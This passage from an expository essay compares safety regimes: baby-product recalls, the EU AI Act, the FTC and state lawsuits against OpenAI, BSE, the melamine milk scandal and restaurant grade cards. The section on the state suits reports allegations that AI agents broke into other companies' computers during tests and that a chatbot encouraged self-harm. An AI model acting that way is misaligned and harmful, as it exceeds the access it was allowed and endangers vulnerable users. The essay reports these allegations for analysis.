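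The recall of the Rock 'n Play Sleeper shows that pooled reports are valuable but can work slowly. Fisher-Price began selling this cradle, which held a baby at an angle, in 2009. Some babies rolled over in it and suffocated. About 3,500 American babies die suddenly in their sleep each year, so a family or coroner who saw one such death had little reason to suspect the cradle. By the time Fisher-Price recalled the cradle in April 2019, the company had sold about 4.7 million, and the CPSC knew of more than 30 deaths. That is roughly one reported death for every 150,000 cradles, too few for any shop or paediatrician to have noticed.

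Buyers did not learn of the pattern from the reporting system. The Act restricts what the CPSC can publish about a named product without first consulting its maker. In early April 2019 the agency and Fisher-Price issued a warning that mentioned ten deaths. Days later the magazine Consumer Reports linked the cradle to at least 32 deaths, using data the CPSC had released to it by mistake. The recall followed that week. Fisher-Price said it stood by the cradle's safety and that parents had used it contrary to the instructions. A death in the cradle does not prove that the cradle caused it, but parents could have taken the number into account if they had known it.

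The recall did not reach everyone, either. In January 2023 the CPSC reported about 70 more deaths, at least eight of them after the recall. Many families had probably bought the cradle second-hand or never heard about the recall.

### Paying for injuries

Product liability lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator. In 1963 California's Supreme Court upheld an award to a man who was hit in the head by a piece of wood while using a home power tool. The court held the manufacturer liable for the defective tool whether or not it had been careless. Most American states adopted this principle, called strict liability. A product can be defective because the factory made it badly, its design is too dangerous, or it lacks a warning.

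The threat of such suits makes a manufacturer look for dangers that officials have never thought of, since it will have to pay for the harm. But the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is fairly easy for a head wound from a power tool but much harder for a disease that appears twenty years later.

The synthetic hormone DES is the best-known example. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers studied eight young women with a type of vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the mothers of 32 healthy women had. The cancer's rarity made the link to DES easy to detect. If DES had caused a few thousand extra cases of a common illness, doctors might never have noticed.

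The daughters still could not sue in the ordinary way, because some 200 companies had made the same drug and few families could say which company's pills the mother had taken. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them sue the main producers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share. Courts have rarely extended this solution to other products. It would suit AI systems badly because, unlike the identical pills, two companies' systems can behave quite differently.

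### Self-certification and market surveillance in Europe

European law imposes a similar duty to report dangerous products, but it requires more before the sale. A toymaker must assess its toy against the legal safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration that the toy complies, and print the CE mark on the toy. No official inspects the toy before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities later buy samples, test them, and order unsafe toys off the market.

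This is self-certification, but with less secrecy than the American exemption for food ingredients. The manufacturer signs the declaration and must show officials the file when they ask. But officials can test only a tiny fraction of the products on sale, so a false declaration may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

For riskier products, including many medical devices, the manufacturer must hire a government-approved outside assessor, known as a notified body. An assessor can miss fraud too. The German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In 2010 French government inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an assessor had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants,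 though it had to act on any evidence that something was wrong.

### Who certifies high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who receives public benefits. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must then certify that it has done so.

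| High-risk AI system | Who certifies it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition and other biometric uses | The developer, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | An outside assessor where the product's own law requires one | 2 August 2028 |

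Under the EU AI Act, nobody outside the company has to examine a hiring or loan-scoring tool before it goes on sale. Biometric systems need an outside assessor while the official standards are missing, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many of the standards under the Act are unfinished. If the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

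A developer can also decide that a system meant for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer cannot do this if the system profiles individuals. This resembles food companies' freedom to exempt their own ingredients, except that the developer must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, so regulators can at least see which exemptions to question. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the 2026 amendments kept this registration but reduced the information it must contain.

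After the sale, the developer must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Market surveillance will be harder than it is for toys. An official can buy a teddy bear and test whether its eyes come off, but needs the developer's documents and data, and probably the bank's records of how it used the system, to find out whether a loan-scoring system treats people fairly.

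### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. They must follow the developer's instructions and put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think a system is dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell staff before using such a system on them, and any organisation whose system helps make decisions about people must tell those people.

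Telling a loan applicant that an algorithm was involved removes one of the obstacles that Knowles and Richards described, since people cannot complain about a system they do not know about. A separate article lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

Article 27 adds an assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment resembles a company-written safety plan, except that the Act does not require an outsider to verify it.

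The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is exempt, though Article 26 still applies. The exemption spares small firms some paperwork, but it leaves out many of the deployers whose decisions people are least able to check.

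None of these deployer duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. According to White & Case, the main reason was to give businesses time to understand standards and procedures that are still being prepared. Companies can hardly certify that they meet unfinished standards, but the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection until December 2027.

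Other parts of the Act already apply. Most of its transparency duties have applied since August 2026, including the duty to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, took effect on 2 December.

### Liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Companies also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from their updates or their failure to supply a safety update.

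The directive addresses the difficulty of proving a cause. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may then try to prove otherwise. Someone injured by an AI medical device would therefore not have to explain how its neural network reached the wrong answer.

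But these presumptions help only people who suffer a type of harm that the directive covers. It does not cover being refused a job or a loan, even if the refusal was discriminatory. The directive also places liability on the manufacturer, so a deployer is usually not liable under it unless it has substantially modified the product. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over other harm from AI. People treated unfairly by a hiring tool must rely on discrimination and data protection law.

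### The FTC and false claims about AI

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so American officials have applied older consumer law to AI. In September 2024 the FTC announced several cases over claims about AI, including one against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

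In a later case, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing put its accuracy on general writing at 53 per cent, little better than chance. Teachers who believed the advertised figure might have accused honest students of cheating, and the students would have had no way to check the tool. The Pfizer rule is easy to apply here because the only question is whether the company has a test that supports the 98 per cent figure.

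The FTC made its orders against DoNotPay and Workado final in 2025, after a change of government, but in December of that year it set aside its own order against Rytr. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews, and the FTC had alleged that people could use it to fake them. The FTC now concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal did not affect the Pfizer rule, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, while the other two concerned what a company had said about its own product. It did show that a change of leadership can undo an FTC order within a year.

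The FTC is still interested in AI companies. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a report that in October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, which it would need in order to compare what the companies claimed with what they knew.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

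State attorneys general enforce similar laws, often with stronger penalties. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company and Altman sold a dangerous product as a safe one. It quotes an OpenAI post that says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and alleges that the chatbot has encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped users plan shootings.

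Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut testing short. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's. The complaint says that OpenAI then tested GPT-4o for one week when months were necessary, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would bear on whether OpenAI had a reasonable basis for its assurances. But much of the evidence in the complaint comes from news reports and former employees. A court has more reason to rely on internal documents, which may come out in the lawsuit.

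The complaint has ten counts, which differ in what Florida has to prove. For the deception claims, the state argues that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It does not need to show that a particular statement led to a particular death. The penalty can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum for a product with millions of users in the state.

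The negligence and defective-design counts require a link between the product and the harm. Florida argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. Florida offers less support for causation, largely asserting that the defects led to injuries and deaths. OpenAI can answer that a person in crisis might have come to harm anyway.

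Courts must also settle whether a chatbot is a product, since strict liability does not normally apply to ideas and advice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The companies settled the case before trial, so it did not settle whether chatbots are products. The EU's directive avoids the dispute by defining software as a product.

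WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond. In late September Florida also asked the court for a temporary injunction, which Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes as a request to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

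### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same lawyers. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

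Arizona's version, summarised by Zweifel-Keegan, shows how much consumer law can cover. The state argues that OpenAI deceived people about safety, human oversight and the app's age rating. It alleges that the company hid features that make users dependent, such as flattery and a human manner, and released an addictive product without adequate age checks or testing. It also objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice, and to OpenAI's failure to contain AI agents that broke into other companies' computers during tests. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California also accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, in a separate suit in November.

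OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, and that no system could be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to its statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company has a point about industry-wide rules, since a suit against OpenAI does not bind a rival whose chatbot may be worse.

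OpenAI had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states doubt that the current product is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Even if the product has improved, that would not excuse any earlier false statements at issue in the deception claims.

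Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so critics may see the suits as political. But such suits can change what companies do. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state.

### When victims cannot trace the cause

Chatbot conversations leave an unusually good record. A family may find months of messages on a dead relative's phone, whereas the buyers of Bradford's poisoned sweets destroyed the evidence by eating them. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University.

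Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI. The company answered that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury can at least read the messages when it decides the case.

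Someone refused a loan has no such record to show a jury. Suppose a sound scoring system would refuse 300 out of 1,000 applicants, and a faulty one refuses those 300 and another 100 who deserved a loan. Each of the 400 then has a one in four chance of having been refused because of the fault. If a court had only these figures and asked whether the fault more likely than not caused each refusal, it would have to reject all 400 claims, although 100 are justified. Likewise, unless a product at least doubles the risk of a disease, statistics alone will not show that it probably caused any one person's case.

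If a fault does $10 million of harm but victims trace only a twentieth of it to the company, the company can expect to pay $500,000. It then has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a repair that would prevent all of the harm. A court could in theory multiply the damages by 20, but it would need to know how many victims had failed to sue. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules are more useful than lawsuits where injurers are likely to escape suit in this way, or could not afford to pay for all the harm. He also thought lawsuits work better where companies know much more about the risks than regulators do, which is often true of AI.

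State suits solve part of the problem, because an attorney general can act on a pattern without finding every victim. But someone must first notice the pattern. Suits over chatbots began with users and families who saw something wrong on a screen. With a loan-scoring system, the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, and the bank has the records. An inspector with access to those records could run the 1,000 applications through a corrected system and identify the 100 people, even if none of them had complained.

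Lawsuits also come too late for harm that nobody can undo. In its complaint, as quoted by Fortune, Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" from OpenAI's conduct. That may be courtroom exaggeration, but no damages award could repair such a collapse. This is probably why Florida asked for outside guardrails on new models, and why the other states want injunctions that, according to Zweifel-Keegan, could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. If the courts agree, judges will be setting conditions for AI development case by case, and for one company. For drugs, legislators gave that work to a specialist agency.

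Enforcement after harm is too weak on its own for most everyday decisions about people, because no individual can see the harm. The AI Act's logs and notices should help once they apply, since they give officials and applicants something to examine. But an employer may delete the logs after six months unless another law requires longer storage, so a rejected applicant who becomes suspicious a year later may find them gone.

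## Mad cow disease, melamine milk and distrust of the regulator

Government inspections help buyers only if buyers trust the inspectors. British officials lost the public's trust in 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, and Chinese officials lost it in 2008 over melamine in infant formula.

### Beef and the farming ministry

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Government vets in Britain identified it in late 1986 and soon traced its spread to feed that contained the ground-up remains of other cattle. The infectious agent, a misfolded protein called a prion, survives ordinary cooking, and any human illness would take years to appear. People could not protect themselves by cooking meat thoroughly, as they could against trichinosis, so they depended on officials.

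Those officials worked for the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which had to both protect people who ate beef and promote the farms and firms that produced it. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its scientists could tell outsiders about the disease. Sick cattle could legally go into human food until August 1988. In November 1989 the government banned the use in food of brains, spinal cords and other organs likely to carry the infection.

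While taking these precautions, ministers told the public there was nothing to fear. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers often quoted the judgment without the warning. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In 1994 another minister assured Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children".

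On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that a surveillance unit had found a previously unrecognised pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in ten people under 42 (Hansard, 1996). The government's expert committee on BSE (SEAC) thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban.

Dorrell stressed that there was still no scientific proof of a link, and that the risk from eating beef was now probably extremely small. He added that the chief medical officer would continue to eat beef. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, asked whether the chief medical officer would feed it to his grandchildren, and complained of "too much reassurance and too little action". Dorrell had no specific advice about children, because the committee would not consider the question until the weekend.

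Beef sales in Britain fell by about 40 per cent at first, and within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. On 25 March the agriculture minister told the Commons that rebuilding "consumer and market confidence" was second in importance only to the new safety measures (Hansard, 1996). The new disease, variant CJD, eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

### What the Phillips inquiry found

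A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that ministers had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had worried mainly that the public would overreact. It did not find that they had lied, or that MAFF's policy had been to favour farmers over consumers. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the government announced the probable link.

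The government's reassurances had also weakened its safety measures. It had banned the organs in case BSE could infect people, but it did not make this clear to the slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who had to carry out the ban. Those who thought the ban was a formality had little reason to be thorough. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed inspection. Ministers were citing the ban as grounds for calling beef safe, but some plants were not following it.

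The scientists had also taken on work outside their role. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the findings, recounts that SEAC's chairman wrote a letter expressing "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. The commentary agrees with the inquiry that SEAC should have advised the government without appearing to support the beef market. MAFF and the health department had virtually let the committee set policy. Scientists can estimate the chance that a school lunch will infect a child, but someone whom voters can remove should decide whether that chance is low enough. Dorrell nevertheless told the Commons in 1996 that it would be "a great mistake" for a non-scientist to second-guess the advice.

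The inquiry recommended openness, including about what nobody yet knew, and thought that the public would respond rationally. The collapse in beef sales followed years of reassurance, so it does not show that an honest warning in 1989 would have caused the panic ministers feared. A better comparison is the government's December 1997 ban on selling beef on the bone. SEAC had estimated a 5 per cent chance that such beef would cause even one case of variant CJD in the following year. Many shoppers heard the figure and thought the ban absurd, and some butchers openly defied it.

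### Why a sincere ministry was not enough

There was reason to separate MAFF's two duties even if it had not favoured farmers, because nobody outside the ministry could tell whether it had. An assurance is worth less from a body that would probably have given it whether or not it was true.

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that beef is safe. A body with no stake in the trade would call beef safe 95 per cent of the time if it was safe, and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. If that body says beef is safe, the shopper should raise the estimate to about 92 per cent. Now suppose the assurance comes from a ministry that also promotes beef, and the shopper expects it to call beef safe 99 per cent of the time if it is safe and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. The estimate should then rise only to about 74 per cent. Even if the ministry is honest, a shopper who cannot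 see how it reached its view learns almost nothing from its assurance.

### The Food Standards Agency

Philip James, a nutrition scientist, had proposed a new body in a 1997 report written for Tony Blair, who became prime minister that May. Farmers Weekly's *NFU offers qualified welcome for plough to plate agency* lists his main concerns as the conflict of interests at MAFF and poor coordination between the bodies responsible for food. James also wrote that "secrecy characterises decision-making", in a passage quoted in Marketing Week's *A Grubby Business*, and that people thought political and industrial interests decided questions of food safety. More than 630 organisations and individuals replied to the government's consultation, according to Hansard (1997), and separating regulation from promotion had widespread support.

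The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000. Its main objective, under the *Food Standards Act 1999*, is to protect public health from food-related risks and otherwise protect consumers' interests. It has no duty to promote farming or the food industry. It answers to Parliament through health ministers.

The *Food Standards Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999) explain how the separation works. A board of 10 to 14 people runs the agency, and members do not represent any industry. They must declare their private interests in a public register. Owning shares in a food company does not automatically disqualify someone, but ministers must consider whether it would compromise them. The agency can send people into farms and factories to gather information. It also audits the local councils that do most of the country's food inspection, and must publish comparable figures on its own performance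 as an enforcer.

The agency can also publish its advice to ministers, including awkward warnings that a minister could have kept private had they come from MAFF's staff. Ministers remain free to reject the advice, but would normally have to explain why. The Act also requires the agency to take account of uncertainty in the evidence. Ministers had played down such uncertainty over BSE.

The Food Standards Agency's first statement of objectives (2000) promised a code of practice on openness. The agency's board discusses policy and takes decisions at meetings that anyone can watch. This lets outsiders hear the doubts and disagreements behind its advice, so they no longer have to guess how often the agency would call something safe when it was not.

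Critics thought the separation was incomplete. James had wanted the state to fund the agency, but the government planned to make industry contribute. Times Higher Education's *Watchdog to bark or bite?* described this as a danger to the agency's independence. Ministers later proposed a flat charge of £90 a year on food businesses, then dropped it after protests. A uniform charge that no company could withhold would have given the industry little leverage, so the danger was probably smaller than critics feared.

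A writer in the New Statesman complained in 2000 that MAFF had kept control of pesticides, veterinary medicines and BSE. The government defended this, at least for diseases that animals catch from feed, on the grounds that MAFF had the vets. That is a fair reason to leave the work with the ministry, but it kept MAFF in charge of the disease that had destroyed its credibility.

The government abolished MAFF in 2001, after a foot-and-mouth epidemic, and gave most of its work to a new environment and farming department. The government held its inquiries into the epidemic in private. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the Phillips inquiry, called this a mistake and said officials had not learned one or two of the lessons of BSE, Just Food reported.

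The separation later weakened. In 2010 ministers moved nutrition policy in England from the FSA to the health department, and most policy on food labelling and composition to the farming department. Three years later, inspectors found horse meat in products sold as beef, and the National Audit Office reported that the divided responsibilities had caused confusion.

Despite the FSA's openness, many of the people consulted for a 2005 review by Brenda Dean thought the agency leaned towards genetically modified food and against organic farming. But British shoppers were among the more trusting in a 2002 comparison of six European countries, so the damage from BSE was not permanent.

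### Assessing risk and managing it in Europe

BSE also discredited the European Commission. In 1997 a committee of the European Parliament accused it of putting the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission responded by moving its scientific food committees out of the departments responsible for farming and industry. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

European law separates *risk assessment*, the scientific work of estimating how likely and serious a harm is, from *risk management*, the political decision about what to do. EFSA's scientists might conclude that a sweetener is safe up to a certain daily amount. The Commission and national governments then decide whether to permit it, in which foods and with what label. They can consider cost and public opinion, but must do so openly, because EFSA has already published its assessment. The separation also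 protects the scientists from having to reach a conclusion that suits the market.

Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, who wrote a book on the BSE affair, doubt that scientific risk assessment can be neatly separated from political choices. Before scientists assess a risk, someone has to choose which harms count, which groups of people to consider and how much evidence is enough. A panel that looks only at healthy adults may honestly report a low risk and miss the danger to infants. In their view, politicians should make those choices explicitly at the start, because otherwise scientists will make them without anyone noticing.

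The EU's Court of Auditors found in 2012 that EFSA was not managing its experts' conflicts of interest adequately. Other critics have objected that the safety studies EFSA reviews normally come from the companies seeking approval, as they do at the American FDA. When EFSA decided in 2015 that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, opponents could not examine all the company studies behind the decision. An EU court ordered the release of some of them in 2019. Since March 2021 EFSA has had to publish most studies early in its review, and companies have had to register studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

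### How melamine passed for protein

The Chinese scandal began with the test that dairies used to measure protein in milk. Many dairies bought milk from small farms through middlemen who ran collecting stations. A middleman could add water to have more to sell, but this lowered the protein content. Protein had become an obvious thing to check after 2004, when formula with almost none in it killed at least a dozen babies in Anhui province.

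Laboratories usually estimate milk's protein content by measuring its nitrogen content and multiplying by 6.38, because milk protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about 67 per cent nitrogen, according to the International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010). The test therefore counts each gram of melamine as roughly 4.3 grams of protein (0.67 × 6.38).

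If a middleman adds one litre of water to every three litres of milk containing 3.2 per cent protein, the protein falls to 2.4 per cent, below the legal minimum at the time of 2.95 per cent. About 1.3 grams of melamine per kilogram brings the measured protein back up to that minimum.

| Milk | Real protein | Measured protein | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted | 3.2% | 3.2% | Passes |
| Three parts milk, one part water | 2.4% | 2.4% | Fails |
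| The same, with 1.3 g of melamine per kg | 2.4% | 2.95% | Passes |

Like the people who added melamine to milk, some dairymen in 1902 had learned to satisfy a test, in their case by diluting good milk until it just met the British minimum. Their customers got only thinner milk, but melamine can form stones in a baby's kidneys.

Chemists could have defeated the trick by adding acid to make the protein settle out, then measuring the nitrogen only in the solid. They could also have tested for melamine itself, and officials had reason to consider it. Scientific American's *Again with the melamine?* notes that in 2007, melamine in pet food exported from China sickened thousands of dogs and cats in North America and killed hundreds.

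### Sanlu and the missing inspections

Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of infant formula, held an official exemption from routine quality inspection. Under a scheme begun in 2000, a product that had repeatedly passed government tests could go three years without another test, and its maker could advertise the exemption. The scheme freed inspectors to concentrate on firms with worse records. But it relied on Sanlu's past results, while much of the danger came from suppliers who could start adding melamine at any time.

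The exemption probably explains only part of the failure. Routine inspectors would have used the nitrogen test, and melamine was added to the milk so that it would pass. When officials finally tested for melamine itself in September 2008, they found it in formula from 22 of 109 manufacturers. Sanlu's was the worst, with up to 2,563 milligrams per kilogram, according to *The Melamine Incident*. In 2010 an international meeting set the first global limits, including 1 milligram per kilogram for powdered formula, according to *UN food safety meeting sets melamine limit* in Quality Assurance Magazine.

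Sanlu and local officials also kept quiet. Parents had been complaining about their children's discoloured urine since December 2007, and the first known death was on 1 May 2008. Sanlu's board learned of the contamination on 2 August, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy cooperative that owned 43 per cent of Sanlu and had three directors on its board, said it had pushed for an immediate recall. Food Ingredients First's *Melamine tainted milk crisis spirals in China* (2008) reports that Fonterra blamed local officials for taking too long to warn the public. Fonterra had its own reputation to protect, but the public did not hear of the danger until September.

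The official figures then grew month by month. In mid-September, UN News' *UN calls for better Chinese regulation of infant foods* (2008) reported more than 6,000 cases. A week later, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008) put the number of children who had sought treatment at nearly 40,000. The health ministry later counted about 294,000 affected children, 51,900 of whom were admitted to hospital, and six deaths. RNZ explained that the total rose so much because earlier counts had covered only children treated in hospital. Chen's *What Can We Learn from the 2008 Melamine Crisis in China?* reports that most of the 294,000 had no symptoms and that doctors found the stones when they examined the children. Parents who watched the official count rise had little reason to believe the next announcement.

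### Parents turn to foreign formula

Many parents stopped buying Chinese formula if they could afford to. Travellers brought tins home from Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand and Europe, and Chinese people living abroad began buying formula and selling it by post. Shops in Hong Kong ran short, and in March 2013 its government made it a crime to leave with more than 1.8 kilograms, about two tins. British supermarkets rationed formula the same year. Buyers abroad were wary of other Chinese dairy products too, and exports in October 2008 were 92 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Chinese health authorities release official milk scandal numbers*.

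Parents who bought foreign formula were falling back on their own distrust after a public check had failed. But they couldn't test a Dutch tin for melamine any more than a Chinese one, so they were relying on Dutch inspectors instead of Chinese ones. Families without money or relatives abroad could not do even that. Foreign formula was also expensive, and in 2013 China's competition authority fined six formula companies, most of them foreign, about 670 million yuan for keeping retail prices up. A foreign name was not complete protection either. Fonterra's directors had sat on Sanlu's board, and in 2016 police broke up a gang that had sold thousands of tins of fake foreign-brand formula.

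### Reforms and the recovery of Chinese brands

Within days of the scandal, the central government abolished inspection exemptions for food, and the 2009 Food Safety Law forbade officials to grant new ones. Courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and the state executed two men who had made or sold adulterated supplies. The government was less willing to accept scrutiny from parents. Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, had set up a website for affected families. In 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for disturbing public order.

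In 2010 the health ministry also lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95 to 2.8 per cent. Critics accused it of giving in to the dairy industry. Its defenders answered that many small farmers could not meet the old minimum honestly, so the rule had encouraged them to cheat. Both claims could be true. A standard that honest producers often fail gives them a motive to cheat, but lowering it doesn't make the test more secure.

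A stricter law in 2015 required formula makers to test every batch before sale and to register each recipe with the national regulator. From 2018 a factory could normally make no more than three brands and nine recipes. This limit removed hundreds of obscure products from shops, so inspectors had fewer to monitor. New nutritional standards took effect in 2023, and companies had to register their recipes again.

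Foreign brands held more than half of the Chinese infant formula market by the middle of the 2010s, but domestic ones had regained the lead by about 2020, with Feihe as the largest seller. Better inspection may have helped, but so did other changes. Feihe spent heavily on advertising its formula as better suited to Chinese babies, and sold it in smaller cities where foreign companies were weak. The pandemic then stopped many of the travellers who had brought tins home from abroad. In 2025, foreign makers such as Danone and a2 Milk were still reporting higher sales in China, although births had fallen by nearly half since 2016.

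## Published check results, from restaurant grades to New York's hiring-software audits

An official who inspects a kitchen can close it or fine its owner, and can also publish the findings. Publishing costs little and lets customers decide what to avoid, so it combines an institutional check with customers' own distrust. It works only if people see the results, understand them and can act on them. Economists and lawyers have studied the practice most closely in restaurants. New York City has since applied the same idea to the software employers use to screen job applicants.

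### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for many years, but until then restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

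An inspection starts from 100 points, and the inspector deducts a set number for each fault. Under the 1998 rules, the deduction was 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches, and 2 for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant with only those three faults would have scored 90 and posted an A in its window.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used the change to test whether informing customers improves a product. Los Angeles County contains 88 self-governing cities, and each could decide whether restaurants had to display their cards. Inspectors issued cards everywhere, so the two economists could compare compulsory with voluntary display, and both with the years before. They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, tax records of quarterly revenue for 13,544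 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but much of the increase came from changes in the scoring rules. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, and voluntary display by 3.25 points. Before the cards, a restaurant's takings did not change when its hygiene score did. Under compulsory display, takings rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

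Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors were more lenient. Jin and Leslie suspected some leniency because an unusually large number of restaurants now scored exactly 90. They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Their full analysis estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by about 20 per cent.

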